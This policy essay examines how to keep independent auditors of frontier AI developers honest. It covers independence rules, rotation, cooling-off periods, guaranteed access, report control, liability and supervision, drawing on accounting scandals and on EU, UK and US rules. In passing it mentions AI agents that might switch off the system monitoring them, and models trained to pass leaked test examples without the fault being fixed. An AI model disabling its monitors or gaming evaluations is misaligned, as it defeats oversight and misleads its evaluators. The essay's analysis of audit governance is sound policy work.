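Under the Act, a national authority must designate each notified body and keep monitoring it. The body must be independent of the system's maker, the maker's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The body may not help design, develop or market high-risk AI systems, or sell consulting that could compromise its independence. The authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation, and the European Commission can investigate if it doubts the body's competence.

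The maker usually chooses and pays the notified body, as PIP did with TÜV Rheinland. But for biometric systems meant for the police or for immigration and asylum authorities, a public regulator takes the notified body's place, so the maker cannot choose its assessor.

In 2026 the EU postponed most of these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay gives governments time to designate notified bodies before companies need them, which the EU did not manage with medical devices.

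Chatbots and other general-purpose models do not need a notified body. Their developers can show compliance with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter agree to have independent evaluators test any of their models that may pose systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm across the EU. The evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk and adequate information security.

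The code lets a developer skip the outside test in two cases. The first is when its model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The second is when it has looked for qualified evaluators and found none, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days. The second exception is realistic while evaluators are scarce, but a developer could also use it by offering terms that no serious evaluator would accept. Regulators would need to see the terms offered as well as evidence that nobody accepted them.

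Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also check an evaluator's conclusions by testing a model itself or appointing independent experts to do so, which few American states can do. But the fines fall on the developer, and the AI Act does not require evaluators to hold a licence that could be revoked.

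### Britain starts with a profession

Britain has no law on AI auditors. In September 2025 its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, which considered three ways to improve quality. The government could certify individual practitioners, certify the methods they use, or have the national accreditor approve whole firms.

The department preferred to begin with people because the other two options need settled standards to certify against, and it judged that standards for AI assurance were not yet mature enough. It planned a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics, map the skills that auditors need and set out what information companies should give them. It also announced an £11 million fund for new methods of assurance.

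Building a profession in this order is reasonable but slow. A certificate for individuals shows that the holder has studied, which is useful to clients who can't judge an auditor themselves. But the exam cheating at KPMG and Ernst & Young is a reason not to expect too much from it, and British AI auditors wouldn't have to hold the certificate.

### How the rules compare

The last column gives the penalty for a bad auditor, not for the company it audits. The table lists the November recommendations as proposals, and Britain's plans are voluntary.

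| Rule | Who must be audited | Who chooses and pays | Entry test | Independence rule | Inspection of auditors | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 1405 | Nobody | Usually the auditee | Registration, without proof of competence | No interest likely to impair judgement; no auditing of own work; 12-month rule for former employees | Only after a complaint | Removal from the registry; referral to the Attorney General |
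| California, SB 813 | Nobody | Usually the auditee | Designation by a state agency | No payment tied to results; no operational or management dependence | None required; annual report on methods | Suspension or loss of designation |
| California, November recommendations | Large frontier developers, continually | Officials might assign the IVO | State licence | Enough independence to keep the licence | State sees unredacted findings | Loss of licence |
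| Illinois | Large frontier developers, yearly from 2028 | Apparently the developer | Thin | Auditor must be independent | None apparent | No licence to lose |
| New York, RAISE Act | Nobody | The developer, if it uses an evaluator | None | None | None | None |
| EU AI Act, notified bodies | Some biometric systems and some regulated products | Usually the maker | Designation by a national authority | No role in design; no compromising consulting | Monitoring by the national authority | Restriction, suspension or loss of designation |
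| EU code for general-purpose models | Signatories' models with systemic risk, with exceptions | The developer | Expertise and information security | Evaluator must be independent and external | None, but the Commission can test the model itself | None |
| UK roadmap | Nobody | The client | Voluntary certificate planned | Voluntary code of ethics planned | None | None yet |

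## Which independence rules suit AI auditors?

The new AI laws mostly require auditors to be independent but set few numerical limits. Accounting law has had such limits for years. The American limits are in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 107–204* (2002). The European limits are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014* (2014), usually called the Audit Regulation, and in a directive on auditors consolidated by the European Union (2026). The figures below apply to auditors of listed companies and, in the EU, also to auditors of banks and insurers.

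| Rule | Sarbanes-Oxley | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory work | Eight named services banned; others need advance approval from the client's audit committee | A longer list banned; other services capped at 70% of the average audit fee over three years |
| Income from one client | No limit | Extra checks above 15% for three years running, then at most two more years |
| Rotation of people | Lead and reviewing partners leave after five years | Key partners leave after seven years and stay away for three |
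| Rotation of firms | None, only a study | After ten years, or up to 20 with a public tender or 24 with joint auditors; then four years away |
| Cooling-off | A firm may not audit a company if one of its top executives worked on that audit for the firm in the previous year | A key partner waits two years before taking a senior post at the client |
| Shareholdings | Left to SEC rules | No direct stake in the client; diversified funds allowed |

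These rules suit a market with thousands of clients and a large trained profession. Frontier AI has about five large clients, and in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety evaluation of frontier models.

### Advice and repairs

Studies of advisory fees have mostly found no harm to the average audit, so the case for a ban rests more on the temptation these fees create than on proven harm. The EU's cap on them changed what some companies bought. The European Commission's *Study on the Audit Directive* (2022) counted 234 companies that exceeded the cap in 2015, before it applied. More than half of them had come below it by 2018, but another 84 had gone above it, so as many as 200 may have been above it that year.

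In AI, the most important kind of advice is help with repairs. An evaluator that finds a way past a model's safeguards may be the best outsider to design a better safeguard. But if it later certifies the repaired model, it is judging its own work and would be embarrassed by a bad result. The Audit Regulation is strict about the same problem in accounting. If another firm in the auditor's network designs financial controls for a client's foreign subsidiary, the regulation presumes that no safeguard can restore the auditor's independence.

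An AI auditor could reasonably describe a fault, show how to reproduce it and retest the model, as long as somebody else designs the fix. The auditor should also keep some tests secret, because a developer that has seen every failed example can train the model to pass those examples without removing the fault.

Separating repairs from certification doesn't have to waste scarce experts, since an evaluator could help one developer with repairs and certify another. But two evaluators should not certify each other's repairs, for the same reason that the American accountants' association did not let two firms review each other.

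The EU directive also bars audit firms from rewarding audit staff for selling other services to the client they audit. The same ban would be easy to apply to AI auditors.

### A limit on income from one client

The EU's 15 per cent figure triggers extra checks rather than a flat ban. An auditor that exceeds it for three years must discuss the risk with the client's audit committee, the directors who oversee the audit. The committee considers whether another auditor should review the work before the report comes out. If the share stays above 15 per cent, the committee can keep the auditor for up to two more years.

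Under a strict 15 per cent limit, an auditor would need at least seven clients, since six equal clients would each supply 16.7 per cent of its income. There are only five frontier developers, so an auditor that worked for all of them could earn at most 75 per cent of its income from them and would have to earn the rest elsewhere.

| Limit per client | Fewest equal clients | Most income from five developers | Least income from elsewhere |
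|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 15% | 7 | 75% | 25% |
| 20% | 5 | 100% | None |

Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need a higher limit than the usual 10 or 15 per cent. At 20 per cent, an auditor could earn all its income from frontier audits only if all five developers hired it and paid the same fee. If one left, each of the other four would supply 25 per cent of the auditor's income, which is over the limit.

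If the labs let each evaluation organisation work for only one of them, an auditor that could earn no more than 15 per cent of its income from one client would need to earn at least 85 per cent outside frontier AI. To take on a $3 million audit, it would need a total income of at least $20 million. Large consulting firms could easily meet this requirement, but many specialist evaluators could not.

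Meeting the limit would not necessarily make a large firm more independent. Andersen would have met it easily, even though its Houston partners depended on Enron. An income limit for AI auditors should therefore also cover each lead auditor's personal income and count money paid to the auditor's parent and sister companies. New evaluators need a few years to find other clients, as the EU allows. But the supervisor should decide on any extension, rather than the audit committee, which belongs to the company under audit.

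### Rotation of people and firms

Rotation is meant to bring in a new perspective and keep auditors from getting too friendly with their clients. It also gives the outgoing auditor a reason to be careful, because its successor may find what it missed.

A fixed end date lowers R, the value of the client in the honesty condition. Suppose a client brings $300,000 of profit a year, with d still at 0.4 and p at 0.05. If the auditor expects ten more years of work, exposure must cost it $24 million to keep it honest. If it expects only one more year, $2.4 million is enough. But a new auditor knows less about the client, and one that must leave soon has less reason to learn about it.

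Governments have changed their minds about requiring companies to rotate audit firms. Florio (2024), in *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation*, reports that Italy has required rotation since 1975, while South Korea introduced the requirement in 2006 and dropped it in 2010. The PCAOB raised the idea in 2011 and received 684 comment letters, most of them opposed. The US House of Representatives then voted to prohibit the PCAOB from requiring rotation.

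Florio reviewed 128 studies of compulsory rotation, most of them about rotating firms. Favourable and unfavourable results were about equally common until 2015, and favourable ones have been slightly more common since. The results depend on the country, the research method and the kind of rotation, so a simple count is weak evidence for or against rotation.

The evidence on rotating partners is clearer, at least for the United States. Gipper, Hail and Leuz, in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, used PCAOB data for 2008 to 2014. According to CPA Practice Advisor, the study covered 3,300 clients of the six largest firms and 2,385 mandatory partner rotations. Audit quality did not decline as partners stayed longer, and new partners brought little benefit from a fresh look. Some firms had the next partner shadow the old one before the handover, which makes the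 change smoother but may also pass on the old partner's assumptions.

Changing the audit firm seems to have larger effects, both good and bad, than changing only the partner. In the 2017 working paper, Gipper and colleagues found that changing firms was more disruptive than compulsory partner changes and more likely to affect quality. In *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, Federsel (2024) examined the main risks that European auditors describe in their reports and found evidence that new firms took a fresh look. New partners within the same firm had less influence. In the Netherlands, however, errors were more likely in a new firm's first year.

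The EU also hoped that rotation would help smaller audit firms compete. The European Commission's study found that the four largest firms kept their high market share, and *Auditor Concentration after a Regulatory Experiment* estimates that rotation reduced concentration little or not at all. Clients that had to leave one large firm mostly went to another.

AI developers have even fewer audit firms to rotate among. If an auditor may serve for T years and must then stay away for G years, each developer needs at least 1 + G/T qualified auditors, rounded up. The EU's limit of ten years of service followed by four years away would require only two auditors, but Anthropic has existed for less than ten years. With the same four years away, a two-year term would require three auditors and a one-year term would require five. All of them would need to understand the developer's systems well enough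 to audit them.

Rotating the people who lead an assessment would be a better first step than rotating firms, especially if those people work inside the developer. A second evaluator could also occasionally repeat part of the work, which would bring a fresh view without losing what the first evaluator has learned. If the state later requires firms to rotate, the developer should not choose the replacement, because every change would give it another chance to shop for a lenient auditor.

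### Moving between auditor and developer

The EU restricts moves between auditors and their clients in both directions. An auditor who recently worked for a client may be judging former colleagues' work or even their own, so auditors may not work on an audit if they held a job with the client during the period the accounts cover and that job could cause a conflict of interest. Key partners must wait two years before taking a senior management or board post at a client. The EU's highest court held in 2021 that a partner breaks this rule by agreeing the contract during the wait, even if the job starts later, as the law blog post *European Union* (2021) explains.

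Studies of former auditors hired by clients have had mixed results. *Former Audit Partners and Abnormal Accruals* (Menon and Williams, 2004) found larger discretionary accruals at companies that employed former audit partners as executives or directors. *The Auditor-to-Client Revolving Door and Earnings Quality* (Geiger, North and O'Connell, 2005) found no sign of worse accounts at companies that had hired finance staff from their auditor. Such studies also miss auditors who were lenient with a client in the hope of a job but never got one.

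The American version of the rule could backfire in AI because it disqualifies the whole audit firm. A developer that disliked a strict evaluator could hire that evaluator's lead auditor as its head of safety, and the evaluator would then have to stop auditing the developer for a year. Three other large firms could step in if this happened in accounting, but there may be no good replacement in AI, so it is safer to restrict the individual, as the EU does.

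Cooling-off periods need not exclude many people if they only bar staff from auditing their former employer. Suppose an evaluator has 30 technical staff, nine of whom left AI developers in the past two years, including three who left OpenAI. A two-year rule keeps those three off the OpenAI audit, but they can still audit other developers. If they are the only ones who understand how large training runs work, though, the evaluator loses much more than a tenth of its ability to audit OpenAI.

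Auditors who must wait before joining a developer also lose income. If the developer pays $500,000 more a year, a two-year wait costs the auditor $1 million, and some good people will avoid auditing altogether. The rule could apply only to lead auditors and only to jobs at developers they have recently audited.

As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues propose letting people who have recently left a developer work as subcontractors on a very specific technical task, while someone without such ties leads the audit. This keeps rare knowledge available, but the lead auditor could become a front for a subcontractor who does the real work. Brundage and colleagues reply that fronts are possible under any rules, and suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

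However, a signature does not give the lead auditor the knowledge to challenge the subcontractor. A narrow task can also decide the outcome of the whole audit, such as checking whether a developer's AI agents can switch off the system that monitors them. The compromise is reasonable if subcontractors never assess anything they worked on, the report discloses their former jobs, and a second specialist rechecks their most important results.

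### Shares in AI companies

A ban on shareholdings could be difficult to apply because many AI experts own shares in the companies where they used to work, and shares in a private company can be hard to sell at short notice. Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors hold no direct stake in the developer they audit. Other members of the team could keep their shares if they disclosed them.

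Disclosing shares in the audited company seems too weak a safeguard. If a specialist owns $5 million of shares and a bad report would lower the price by 4 per cent, an honest finding costs that person $200,000. Readers who know about the shares still can't tell how much the specialist softened the finding. Anyone whose judgement could change the result should have to sell their shares first or work on a different audit. Small indirect holdings through index funds matter much less, and the EU allows them.

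Owning shares in a rival of the auditee also creates a conflict of interest. A former Anthropic employee with a large stake in Anthropic could gain from a harsh report on OpenAI. A rule that covers only shares in the auditee would miss this conflict.

### Access that a developer cannot take away

Accounting law can rely on a listed company's need for an audit opinion. If the company hides its ledgers, the auditor can refuse to give a clean opinion. But in most places, an AI developer can refuse to open its systems to an evaluator and still release its model.

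A guarantee of access needs to cover future models as well as the current audit. A developer can retaliate against an auditor without ending their agreement, for instance by answering questions slowly, cutting the auditor's computing quota or inviting a friendlier auditor to test the next model. The rule should specify which models, records and staff the auditor will have access to, how much computing power it gets and how quickly the developer must reply. These terms should last for a fixed period, and only the supervisor should be able to end them early.

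Developers can fairly object that a careless evaluator could leak a model or help somebody steal it. A developer should therefore be able to suspend access immediately after a security breach, as long as the supervisor reviews the decision within days. Access should continue during other disputes. The Audit Regulation already ensures that the authorities learn why an auditor was dismissed or resigned mid-term, and they should also learn why an evaluator lost access.

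Brundage and colleagues add that auditors should draw an adverse inference when a developer refuses access without a good reason. Accountants do something similar when a client withholds evidence. The inference puts pressure on a developer only if customers, insurers or regulators care about the auditor's conclusion.

### Who has the last word on the report

Sarbanes-Oxley makes it illegal for a company's officers to coerce or mislead its auditor in order to make the accounts misleading. AI auditors need similar protection, but a complete ban on redactions would be unwise because their reports contain more that should stay secret than financial audits do, such as weaknesses that criminals could exploit.

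Brundage and colleagues want the developer's board, and in some cases regulators, to receive the full report. The public would get a summary and the auditor's statement that it was fair. The developer could correct factual errors at set points, and the auditor would record its objections. An arbitrator would settle disputes over redactions.

A developer that wants passages removed from an audit report should have to identify the secret in each one by a set deadline. The auditor should be free to publish anything the developer has not justified removing by then. Otherwise, a developer could delay an unfavorable report until it had replaced the model. The terms should also be the same for every auditor, or developers will prefer auditors that accept the most editing.

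### Employees who speak to auditors

Sarbanes-Oxley requires listed companies to give employees a confidential way to report accounting concerns to the audit committee. Employees of AI developers should have a similar channel that also reaches the auditor, since the developer's managers may have contributed to the problem being reported.

After the dismissals at OpenAI, employees elsewhere may reasonably want to know what they can say. A rule could let them answer any question within an audit's scope, and approach the auditor themselves, without asking permission. Confidentiality agreements would not apply to those conversations, but the auditor would have to protect any secrets it heard. The developer could still discipline someone who gave the same secrets to a competitor or a journalist.

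### Would there be enough auditors left?

Strict independence rules could exclude the people who know most about AI, and an auditor with no ties to the industry is not much use if it can't understand a training log. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, raised a related objection to California's auditor bill in 2025. According to a California Assembly analysis, it argued that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards, a framework for professional conduct and sufficient resources. The shortage is real, although software companies also have an interest in avoiding audits.

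The objection applies mainly to rules that restrict who may audit, such as income limits, firm rotation and cooling-off periods. Guaranteed access, editorial control and protection for employees restrict the developer, so they don't exclude any auditors. They may also attract better auditors, because good researchers are more likely to take the work if they can see what they need and publish what they find. These rules should come first, along with separating repairs from certification and banning direct shareholdings for lead auditors. Income limits and cooling-off periods can become stricter as the field grows.

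Governments could also do some of the auditing themselves. Stein and colleagues argue that independence matters more than flexible capacity in a risky industry with few companies. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most sensitive model tests, while private auditors handle governance, security and tests that don't require access to a model's inner workings. A public body in a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff for this. It would be expensive and would compete with private evaluators for experts, but it would provide an alternative where every qualified private auditor has a serious conflict of interest.

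Some exceptions will still be necessary. If the only person outside a developer who understands a safeguard left the developer six months ago, it may be better to use that person than to leave the safeguard unchecked. The supervisor should grant the exception, publish the reason and set an expiry date. It should refuse an exception if the developer caused the shortage of evaluators by offering terms that others would not accept.

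## What penalties would make AI auditors and their supervisors careful?

A penalty is unlikely to deter an auditor from breaking an independence rule, or from passing a system it should have failed, unless it is both likely and severe. Accounting regulators have many penalties available, but they impose most of them late. The delays in this table come from real cases.

| Sanction | What someone has to find | Who usually finds it | How long it took |
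|---|---|---|---|
| Published criticism | Too little evidence behind an opinion | Inspectors who open a sample of files | About a year in the United States |
| Fine | A breach of standards in a particular audit | The regulator, often after the client collapses | Six to ten years in recent British cases |
| Bar on an individual | That person's own negligence or dishonesty | The regulator, from the audit files | Four years for FTX's audit partner |
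| Limit on new clients | Weaknesses across the whole firm | The regulator | Five or six years for PwC in Hong Kong |
| Loss of licence | Fraud, or failure serious enough to end the business | The supervisor | One to three years for BF Borgers |
| Civil damages | A loss that a better audit would have prevented | Liquidators, investors or states that sue | Seven years from lawsuit to settlement for Moody's |
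| Prosecution | Usually a deliberate crime | Police and prosecutors | Six months from Enron's bankruptcy to Andersen's conviction, later overturned |

Many of the heavy penalties in finance followed bankruptcies, in which liquidators examine the failed company's records. AI auditing has no equivalent. A developer may replace an unsafe model before it does any visible harm, and then nobody has a reason to review the auditor's work.

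Inspectors can find a bad audit without waiting for a disaster. In October 2026 the regulator of Abu Dhabi's financial centre fined a small audit firm $65,000 and its lead auditor $35,000 after an on-site inspection, according to Khaleej Times' *ADGM fines audit firm, principal $100,000 over audit failures* (2026).

### When the fine is larger than the auditor

The honesty condition, p × L ≥ d × R, shows why a bigger fine often makes no difference. In the earlier example, honestly failing a $3 million client costs the auditor an expected $1.2 million. Suppose that everything the auditor owns and expects to earn, W, comes to $10 million. It can't lose more than that, so a fine of $100 million deters it no more than a fine of $10 million. The chance of exposure therefore has to reach 12 per cent:

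p ≥ (d × R) / W = (0.4 × $3 million) / $10 million = 0.12

Delay makes this worse. If the penalty comes six years later and the auditor discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, losing $10 million feels like losing $5.6 million today, and p has to reach 21 per cent.

The next table leaves out delay. Its figures are for a case in which inspectors spot a false pass in three quarters of the files they check and nobody else would ever expose one.

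| Auditor's whole worth | Chance of exposure needed | Share of audits to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| $10 million | 12% | 16% |
| $2 million | 60% | 80% |
| $1 million | More than 100% | No share is enough |

Fines cannot deter small auditors enough, so supervisors have to rely on inspection. Checking about one audit in six is demanding but possible, since there are few frontier audits. For an auditor worth $2 million, the supervisor would have to check four audits in five. It would probably be cheaper for the supervisor to assign the auditor, which brings d close to zero.

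Large firms have enough to lose for penalties to make them careful, but the partner in charge of an audit may not share the firm's interests. Hong Kong's audit regulator, the AFRC (2026), found that the property developer Evergrande generated more than 80 per cent of the revenue of the partner who ran its audit. Fining the firm is a weak deterrent for a partner in that position, who would have much more to fear from being personally barred from auditing.

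### What real penalties did

FTX's auditor, Prager Metis, gave the cryptocurrency exchange clean opinions in July 2021 and April 2022, and FTX collapsed in November 2022. In September 2024, Prager Metis agreed to pay $745,000, hire an outside consultant and accept restrictions on taking new audit clients (SEC, 2024).

SEC's *In the Matter of Francis Decker, CPA* (2026) found that Decker, the partner in charge, did not know the standard terminology of crypto trading platforms or how they worked. It also found that the team never understood that Alameda, a trading firm with the same owner as FTX, could borrow almost without limit from FTX. Neither the firm nor Decker admitted the findings. In April 2026 the SEC barred Decker from auditing the companies it regulates, though Decker may apply to return after two years. The accountants' own institute then automatically suspended Decker's membership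 for two years because of the SEC's order, according to AICPA's *Decker, Francis of Old Bridge, NJ* (2026).

A larger fine might not have prevented this. The SEC accused the auditors of negligence, and people who do not realise that they lack the competence for a job are not weighing p × L. Testing the auditors' competence before they took the client would probably have done more, and California's registration scheme does not include such a test.

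PwC's penalties over Evergrande were much bigger. The AFRC found that the auditors had let Evergrande's managers swap out building sites the managers did not want anyone to visit. The auditors had also accepted records of properties as finished when their own visits showed them still under construction. Without admitting liability, PwC's Hong Kong firm agreed in April 2026 to pay HK$1.3 billion ($166 million) in fines and compensation, according to Bloomberg Tax's *PwC Pays $166 Million to Settle HK Evergrande Audit Probe* (2026).

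Mainland China had already fined PwC's firm there 441 million yuan in 2024 and suspended it for six months. Caixin's *PwC’s Evergrande Crisis Deepens With Record Hong Kong Settlement and Criminal Probes* (2026) reports that the firm's clients listed on mainland exchanges fell from 107 to fewer than 30. Its annual revenue dropped by about a billion yuan between 2022 and 2024, more than twice the fine. At least some of the loss was due to the state rather than to PwC's damaged reputation, because many of the departing clients were state-owned, and government rules keep such companies from hiring PwC until about 2028.

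Clients may stay with an auditor that does poor work if the state doesn't push them to leave. BDO, Britain's fifth-largest accounting group, approved accounts of the construction company NMCN that contained more than £21 million of errors. In May 2026 the Financial Reporting Council fined BDO £2 million for its 2019 audit, but reduced the fine to £1.3 million because the firm cooperated. The Irish Times' *BDO fined £2m for ‘pervasive breaches’ in audit of collapsed NMCN* (2026) also reports that the regulator had criticised BDO's audits for five years running, yet BDO had been the most successful mid-sized firm at winning large clients from the Big Four. Those clients may have wanted a lower price or an easier audit, or not cared about the criticism.

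British fines can also take years. In October 2026 Deloitte received a £6.05 million fine for its audits of the transport company Go-Ahead between 2016 and 2020, according to Umesh's *FRC fines Deloitte £6.05m over Go-Ahead Group audit lapses* (2026). The mid-sized auditor of Greensill Capital, a finance company that failed in 2021, was not fined until December 2026. *UK auditors of defunct Greensill Capital fined $922,000* (Prickett, 2026) reports that the sum covered the firm and a partner, for 23 breaches.

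The rating agencies paid the largest sums. S&P agreed in 2015 to pay $1.375 billion to the Justice Department, 19 states and the District of Columbia over its ratings before the financial crisis. Moody's agreed to pay nearly $864 million in a similar settlement with the Justice Department and 21 states in January 2017. Connecticut first sued Moody's in 2010, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Jepsen Leads Multistate Coalition in $863M State-Federal Settlement with Moody's* (2017). Moody's (2017) pointed out that its agreement contained no finding that it had broken any law.

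Scholl argues that because the penalties came so late and were never large enough to threaten an agency's survival, they could not have outweighed the market share that a strict agency would have lost during the boom. That seems right, since an analyst who inflated a rating in 2006 could have changed jobs several times before Moody's settled.

### Too few firms to close

Closing a firm is a supervisor's strongest threat, and the hardest to carry out when few firms remain. Scholl's claim that governments have deliberately avoided closing firms since Andersen is hard to document, but the Hong Kong penalty fits it. The six-month ban stopped PwC from taking on new listed clients but let it keep auditing its existing ones. Caixin reports that PwC audited more than 30 per cent of Hong Kong-listed companies worth over HK$50 billion. A complete ban would have forced them all to look for a new auditor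 at once.

Auditors can work this out in advance. Suppose the auditor worth $10 million expects that, if caught, it has a one in four chance of being closed and will otherwise pay $500,000. Its expected loss if caught is then about $2.9 million, so the chance of exposure needed to deter it rises from 12 per cent to about 42 per cent.

A supervisor of frontier AI auditors would have this problem from the start, because it might have only three or four qualified organisations to supervise. It needs penalties that hurt an organisation without reducing auditing capacity. It could bar the lead auditor, stop the organisation from taking new clients, or make it pay for an outside reviewer on every assessment. If an organisation has to close, technical staff who had no part in the misconduct could move to another auditor under new leadership.

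### The rating agencies refuse to be liable

Checkers can also respond to a penalty by refusing to work. Before 2010, American companies could quote a credit rating in the documents for a bond sale without the rating agency's consent. The Dodd-Frank Act repealed the rule that allowed this. Companies then needed the agency's consent, and an agency that gave it would become legally liable as an expert, as auditors are.

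Treasury & Risk's *Raters Strike Before Ink Is Dry* (2010) reports that the agencies quickly announced they would not let anyone quote their ratings. That froze the market for bonds backed by pools of loans, because SEC rules required the documents for such bonds to include ratings. Morgan Lewis' *Dodd-Frank Act’s Impact on Rating Agencies* (2010) reports that a $1.082 billion sale by Ford's finance company stalled the day after the president signed the act. Ford wrote to the SEC that day, and SEC staff immediately promised not to recommend action against companies that left the ratings out.

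The promise was temporary, but in November the SEC extended it indefinitely (Orrick, *SEC Extends Ford Motor Credit "No Action" Letter*), so the agencies could keep selling ratings without accepting the new liability. In a letter published by Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund (2022), ten critics argued that the SEC had defied the clear intent of Congress.

The SEC had a reasonable excuse, since car loans depended on that market and nobody had prepared a substitute. But the agencies had found that they could defeat a law by refusing together. AI evaluators could do the same, and the consequences might be worse in Europe, where the code for general-purpose models lets a developer skip outside testing if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. A liability rule for AI auditors should therefore come with a long notice period, and accepting the liability should be a condition of the licence,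 so that an auditor cannot refuse it and keep the licensed work.

### Whom should an AI auditor have to compensate?

An AI auditor's contract is with the developer, but a bad audit may harm people who have never heard of either. Courts have worried about auditors' liability to outsiders since at least 1931, when the New York judge Benjamin Cardozo warned against exposing accountants to "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Auditors are generally liable to their client for careless work, but to outsiders only in narrower circumstances that vary by jurisdiction.

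An auditor's client may be badly placed to sue it. Administrators of the failed hospital operator NMC Health sued Ernst & Young for more than £2 billion. The firm settled for £105.5 million, about 5 per cent of the claim (Bloomberg Tax, *EY Pays Over £100 Million to Settle NMC Health Legal Claim*, 2026), without admitting liability. The law firm DAC Beachcroft regrets that the settlement, reached after the trial but before judgment, left open how far a court should reduce damages when the client's own managers were committing fraud. A developer that misled its auditor and then sued it would face the same question.

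Outsiders occasionally get compensation. PwC's Hong Kong settlement set aside HK$1 billion for Evergrande's minority shareholders, and the securities regulator told RTHK (2026) that no auditor of a defunct company had compensated such shareholders before. Someone injured by an AI system in California would find it harder to get money from the system's auditor. The auditor is not required to give its report to anyone but the developer, so the injured person could hardly claim to have relied on it. One solution would be to let the state sue careless auditors on the public's behalf, as states sued the rating agencies. The auditor would then face one plaintiff instead of an unlimited number.

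**Should a passed audit protect the developer?** Supporters of independent verification organizations (IVOs) want a passed audit to help the developer in court. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs, offers developers a "trusted signal" and "legal clarity" in return for volunteering. Weil reports that a 2026 Connecticut law creates a pilot with up to five approved IVOs, whose certificates will help a company in court without shielding it entirely.

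Developers may need some legal benefit to join a voluntary scheme. But a shield against lawsuits, like the presumption that California dropped, would leave fewer lawsuits to expose false passes. Suppose that lawsuits account for half of a 12 per cent chance of exposure, and a shield prevents two thirds of them. The chance falls to 8 per cent, and leniency becomes profitable again for the auditor worth $10 million. California's approach, which treats an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence, avoids most of this problem. A legislature that wants to go further should at least cancel the benefit for any developer that withheld something the auditor asked for.

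**Lawsuits threaten small nonprofits the most.** Ernst & Young's British firm had set aside £184 million for negligence claims and regulatory matters by June 2025, according to City AM's *EY’s legal provisions balloon 300 per cent as audit battles mount*. That is more than three times the funding recently committed to METR, which is rich for a nonprofit evaluator. Unlimited liability could leave the field to big accounting and consulting firms, which can afford lawyers but often know less about AI.

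Evaluators should refuse if a developer offers to cover their legal costs and damages. Prager Metis paid another $1.205 million because it had put such promises into the contracts for more than 200 engagements, and the SEC held that they destroyed its independence. If the client pays for the auditor's mistakes, L shrinks and the auditor has one more reason to keep the client happy.

Legislators could instead cap damages for honest mistakes at a few times the audit fee, with no cap for an auditor that knew its report was false or did not care whether it was. A cap lowers L, so the supervisor would have to inspect more often to compensate. Insurance also helps, but Caixin reports that PwC's policy would cover only tens of millions of Hong Kong dollars of its HK$1 billion settlement.

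### Who keeps the supervisor careful?

A supervisor that never inspects anyone can have a spotless record because it finds nothing to report. Supervisors should therefore publish how many inspections they planned and completed, what share of the files failed, how long each disciplinary case took, and the names of the auditors. An outside body should recheck a sample of their work, as the New York State Comptroller did with New York City's enforcement of its hiring law.

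Supervisors also miss misconduct because firms don't have to report it. KPMG Australia caught 28 staff using AI to cheat in internal exams, including a partner who cheated in a course about AI. Business Standard's *KPMG partner fined A$10,000 for using AI tools to cheat in test* (2026) reports that Australian audit firms do not have to disclose such misconduct to the corporate regulator, which contacted KPMG only after a newspaper mentioned some of the cases. AI auditors should have to report their own serious misconduct and face a heavier penalty if the supervisor learns of it from someone else.

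Under the text of AB 1405 on CalMatters, California's agency must keep complaints about an auditor for ten years after the auditor leaves the registry, but it does not have to answer them. People who complain should get a written decision with reasons by a set date, and be able to ask an independent reviewer to reconsider it. Developers should have the same right, since a supervisor can also be too harsh.

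Funding is a weak point in California's scheme. The agency sets auditors' registration fees at no more than its reasonable costs, so auditors can't bargain over its budget as American accountants once did. But if 50 auditors registered and had to cover the estimated annual cost of $5 million to $10 million, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 on average. Fees that high would drive away small evaluators and make the agency reluctant to expel the auditors who fund it. A compulsory levy on large developers would be safer, especially if the law fixed the formula for several years.

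Finally, a public body should be able to take over the work of the supervisor, or of an auditor that loses its licence mid-assessment. It would need technical staff and secure access to models in advance, and should carry out a few assessments every year to stay in practice. This would also make the threat to close a bad auditor more credible, because the developers it audits could still get their next assessment. The law should specify what triggers a takeover of the supervisor, such as completing fewer than half of its planned inspections for two years running. Otherwise, the government would have to decide during a scandal, while the supervisor argued that it only needed more time.
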